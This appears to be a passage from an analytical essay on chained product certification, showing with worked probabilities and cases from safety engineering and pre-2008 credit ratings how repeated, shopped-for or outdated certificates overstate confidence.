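| Situation | Products with the status | Undeserved | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor passes the product | 820 | 60 | 0.93 |
| A second, independent assessor passes it too | 740 | 18 | 0.98 |
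| A second certificate relies only on the first | 820 | 60 | 0.93 |
| A later law adds an unexamined requirement, which 80% of products meet independently of the first | 820 | 212 | 0.74 |
| The maker may try three independent assessors and keep any pass | 931 | 131 | 0.86 |

The first row comes from 760 passes among the complying products and 60 among the others. The next two rows are easier to follow as odds. Before any assessment, the odds that a product complies are 4 to 1. A pass is about 3.2 times as likely for a product that complies as for one that doesn't (0.95 divided by 0.30), so one pass raises the odds to about 13 to 1, and a second independent pass raises them to about 40 to 1. A certificate that follows automatically from the first relies on the same evidence. Every product that passed gets it, whether or not the product complies, so the odds stay at about 13 to 1.

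Real assessors will often be somewhere in between. If the second laboratory uses similar methods and passes 60% of the bad products that the first one missed, instead of 30%, confidence rises only to 0.95. Repeated evaluations of the same Infineon chips may have added even less confidence.

The fourth row shows a scope gap. The independence assumption makes little difference here, because without it the answer would still be between 0.73 and 0.80. One product in five fails the requirement that nobody examined, so even perfect tests of the first requirement cannot raise confidence in both requirements above 0.80.

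The last row shows the effect of letting makers choose their assessor and try up to three times. This barely helps makers of good products, since nearly all of those pass the first time, but it raises the share of bad products that get a certificate from 30% to 66%. If makers stop at their first pass, a product certified on the first attempt still has a 0.93 probability of being good. The probability falls to a little under 0.5 for the second attempt and 0.06 for the third. Buyers can't tell these certificates apart, which is a good reason for the EU device law rule that manufacturers must disclose earlier refusals.

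Dependence between assessors has the opposite effect here. If all three had the same blind spots, a maker would gain nothing by trying the second and third, and the certificate would still be worth 0.93. Differences between assessors make a second opinion more valuable, but they also give makers more reason to shop around. It is also generous to assume that all three are equally strict, because a maker can go straight to the one with the most lenient reputation.

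### Two arguments for the same claim

Safety engineers have studied how much a second line of evidence adds. They call a case with several lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models one with two legs. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. In the first leg, engineers run thousands of tests without a failure, and in the second they verify the program against its specification.

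The two legs look very different but share a weakness. Testing relies on a test oracle, which is whatever judges whether each result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the oracle may well be wrong too, and then both legs fail for the same reason.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. This is a real improvement, but the remaining doubt is well above the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts. With other assumptions, the gain nearly disappears. In a second example, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062.

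A second leg can even reduce confidence. In an extreme example, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.9996. A successful verification then lowers it to 0.967, although it would raise confidence if it were the only evidence. The drop follows from the model's assumption that a correct specification would expose almost any imperfect program, while a wrong one would let every program pass. Few programs are perfect, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to almost 4%. This also raises the probability that the oracle missed failures in the tests.

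Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers behind this result are unlikely to match what real experts believe. But the mechanism is plausible. If a notified body had certified the mandarin net as a surgical mesh, hospitals would have had good reason to trust its other certificates less.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats each line of evidence as removing some of the ways a claim could be false. Suppose two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence. Together they give 74% if they are independent, 98% if they remove entirely different ways the claim could be false, and still only 49% if they remove the same ones, as when a certificate merely repeats an earlier one.

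Adams's logic gives the same cautious figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined version of his theorem that counts only half the doubt in each of two premises if either premise alone would be enough for the conclusion. For two certificates with a doubt of 0.07 each, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the doubt in the conclusion is no more than 0.07. A lower limit requires evidence that the certificates' errors are at least partly separate.

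Dependence between errors makes a chain more reliable but a backup less useful. If five links tend to fail together, more chains survive intact, but a second laboratory that tends to fail when the first does is of little use. An assurance file usually contains both chains and backups, so neither independence nor dependence is a conservative assumption for the whole file.

### Time and withdrawal

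A link in the chain weakens each year as its evidence becomes outdated. Suppose that 10% of the complying products in the invented market stop complying each year, because of updates or new kinds of attack, and that nobody repairs the products that don't comply. If a certified product has a 0.93 probability of complying when the assessor signs the certificate, that probability falls to 0.68 after three years. The yearly rate may be close to zero for a suture and higher than 10% for a hiring tool.

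The problems also compound. If the maker can try three assessors, the unexamined requirement is included, and 10% of the products that meet both requirements stop meeting them each year, confidence is 0.50 after three years. None of these steps looks scandalous, and the certificate does not change.

Withdrawal should work in the other direction, by removing bad products from the group. Suppose that market surveillance finds 40 of the 60 bad products that one assessor passed, and the assessor withdraws their certificates. Confidence in the remaining certificates rises from 0.93 to 0.97. If only half of these withdrawals take effect under the second law, confidence in the second status is 0.95. The difference is small, but 20 products keep a legal status that somebody already knows they don't deserve, so average confidence is a poor measure of withdrawal failure.

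Withdrawal is also a chain. Someone has to find the fault, the certifier has to act, and the authority under the second law has to hear of it and act too. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example from a study of AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In the example, the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week depends on detecting a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and taking the system offline within one more day.

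The estimated chances of success for these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance that all three succeed, which is 22%, without assuming that the steps are independent. Someone who looked at each step separately might have called the plan shaky, but would probably not have guessed that it had a 78% chance of failing.

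### Repackaged credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, private credit ratings had legal force in banking. The international capital rules, Basel I and II, let banks hold half as much capital against securities with the top rating, AAA, as against other investment-grade securities. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show how small errors grew when banks repackaged loans to obtain that rating.

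A bank pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The junior tranche took the first losses and the senior tranche took the last. For example, two bonds might each have a 10% chance of default, with a senior tranche that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of loss. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10%, so the repackaging has made the senior tranche no safer than either bond.

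Banks then pooled the middle tranches from many such deals and divided them into tranches again. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds, where each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years. The middle tranches of the original pools received only the lowest investment-grade rating, but the middle tranche from the second round received AAA.

They then changed the chance of default to see how much an error in that estimate would matter. At 10% instead of 5%, the original middle tranches lost 8% of their expected payoff, while the repackaged middle tranche lost half and dropped off the bottom of the rating scale. Even at 7.5%, the repackaged tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. Underestimating how often bonds default together had a similar effect.

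Many securities built on American mortgages had this double structure. The bank Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 tranches of one such type in 2007, and 27 of them fell from AAA to "junk".

Issuers of securities paid for their own ratings, as manufacturers pay notified bodies. In 2005 a committee at the Bank for International Settlements thought that the agencies' concern for their reputation would limit this conflict of interest, as it did for ordinary bonds. American regulators later found a message in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But Coval and colleagues put most of the blame on the failure of agencies, investors and regulators to see how fragile the ratings were, rather than on bad faith.

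The comparison between loan securities and product certificates has limits. Tranching turns risky loans into safe-looking securities, but it depends on the loans not failing together, so a mistake about that can be ruinous. When a certificate gains effect under a second law, the first laboratory's mistake carries over at roughly its original size rather than being magnified, and each step adds its own mistakes.

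The closest parallel is a buyer who counts certificates. In the hypothetical market, three independent passes would leave a doubt of less than 1%. If all three certificates rest on one report, the doubt is 7%, about nine times what the buyer thinks. The ratings also show what can happen when a rule gives a private grade a fixed value. Banks had a reason to seek out anything with the grade, and the market produced a lot of it.

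### Objections to the numbers

Many engineers distrust calculations of this kind. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods were trustworthy in practice. Proponents usually supported a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

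One example concerns a safety argument based on a list of hazards. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the method under review lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. It should have fallen much further, because the list almost certainly omitted hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that one should first check whether the argument is logically sound, and calculate only if it is. An argument with a hopeless hazard list would never reach the calculation. This works well for an engineering team that reviews its own safety case, but less well for a chain of certificates, because a scope gap is much like an incomplete hazard list, and often no outsider is required to look for such gaps.

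Their own method can also give odd results. They combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% confidence from an analysis of the program's code, which gives 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are independent enough, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but by their rule for overlapping evidence, the combination should be worth at least as much as the better of the two.

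A more basic objection is that the inputs are guesses. Assessors don't publish the share of bad products they pass, and most couldn't, because they rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. Compliance can also be a matter of judgement, so two competent engineers can disagree about whether a product has the "appropriate level of cybersecurity" that the CRA requires. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that safety claims are rarely certain and expect expert judgement to remain part of the case for them.

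Describing likelihood in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also cite the space shuttle *Challenger* as a case where numbers misled, because managers relied on risk figures that were too low while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

The arithmetic is probably best used for comparisons. It should not be used to tell a water utility that its software is 77% likely to deserve its legal status. But a certificate that repeats another adds nothing whatever numbers are chosen, and the unexamined requirement limits confidence regardless of the assessor's error rate. Regulators could also replace some of the guessed numbers with measurements, using back-checks like those in Gujarat. If they checked the same products after two assessments,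 they could see how often both assessors had missed the same fault.

### When a further step adds evidence

A step in a chain adds evidence about a product if good products are more likely than bad ones to get through it. A fresh test by a different method usually adds evidence. A check that the certificate covers the version on sale usually does too, and may take only a few minutes. A signature on a declaration adds evidence if the threat of a fine stops some makers of bad products from signing. A rule that accepts every valid certificate adds no evidence, though it may save a lot of work.

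An assessor who accepts an earlier result can use the time saved to examine another requirement, which can raise confidence more than repeating the test. In the earlier example, the product had passed on one requirement, the other had not been examined, and confidence that it met both was 0.74. If a second independent assessor repeats the first assessment and passes the product, confidence rises to 0.78. If the same assessor instead accepts the first result, examines the other requirement with the same accuracy and passes the product, confidence rises to 0.86. When assessors are in short supply, this is a strong argument for letting results transfer, provided that somebody uses the saved time to examine the remaining requirement.
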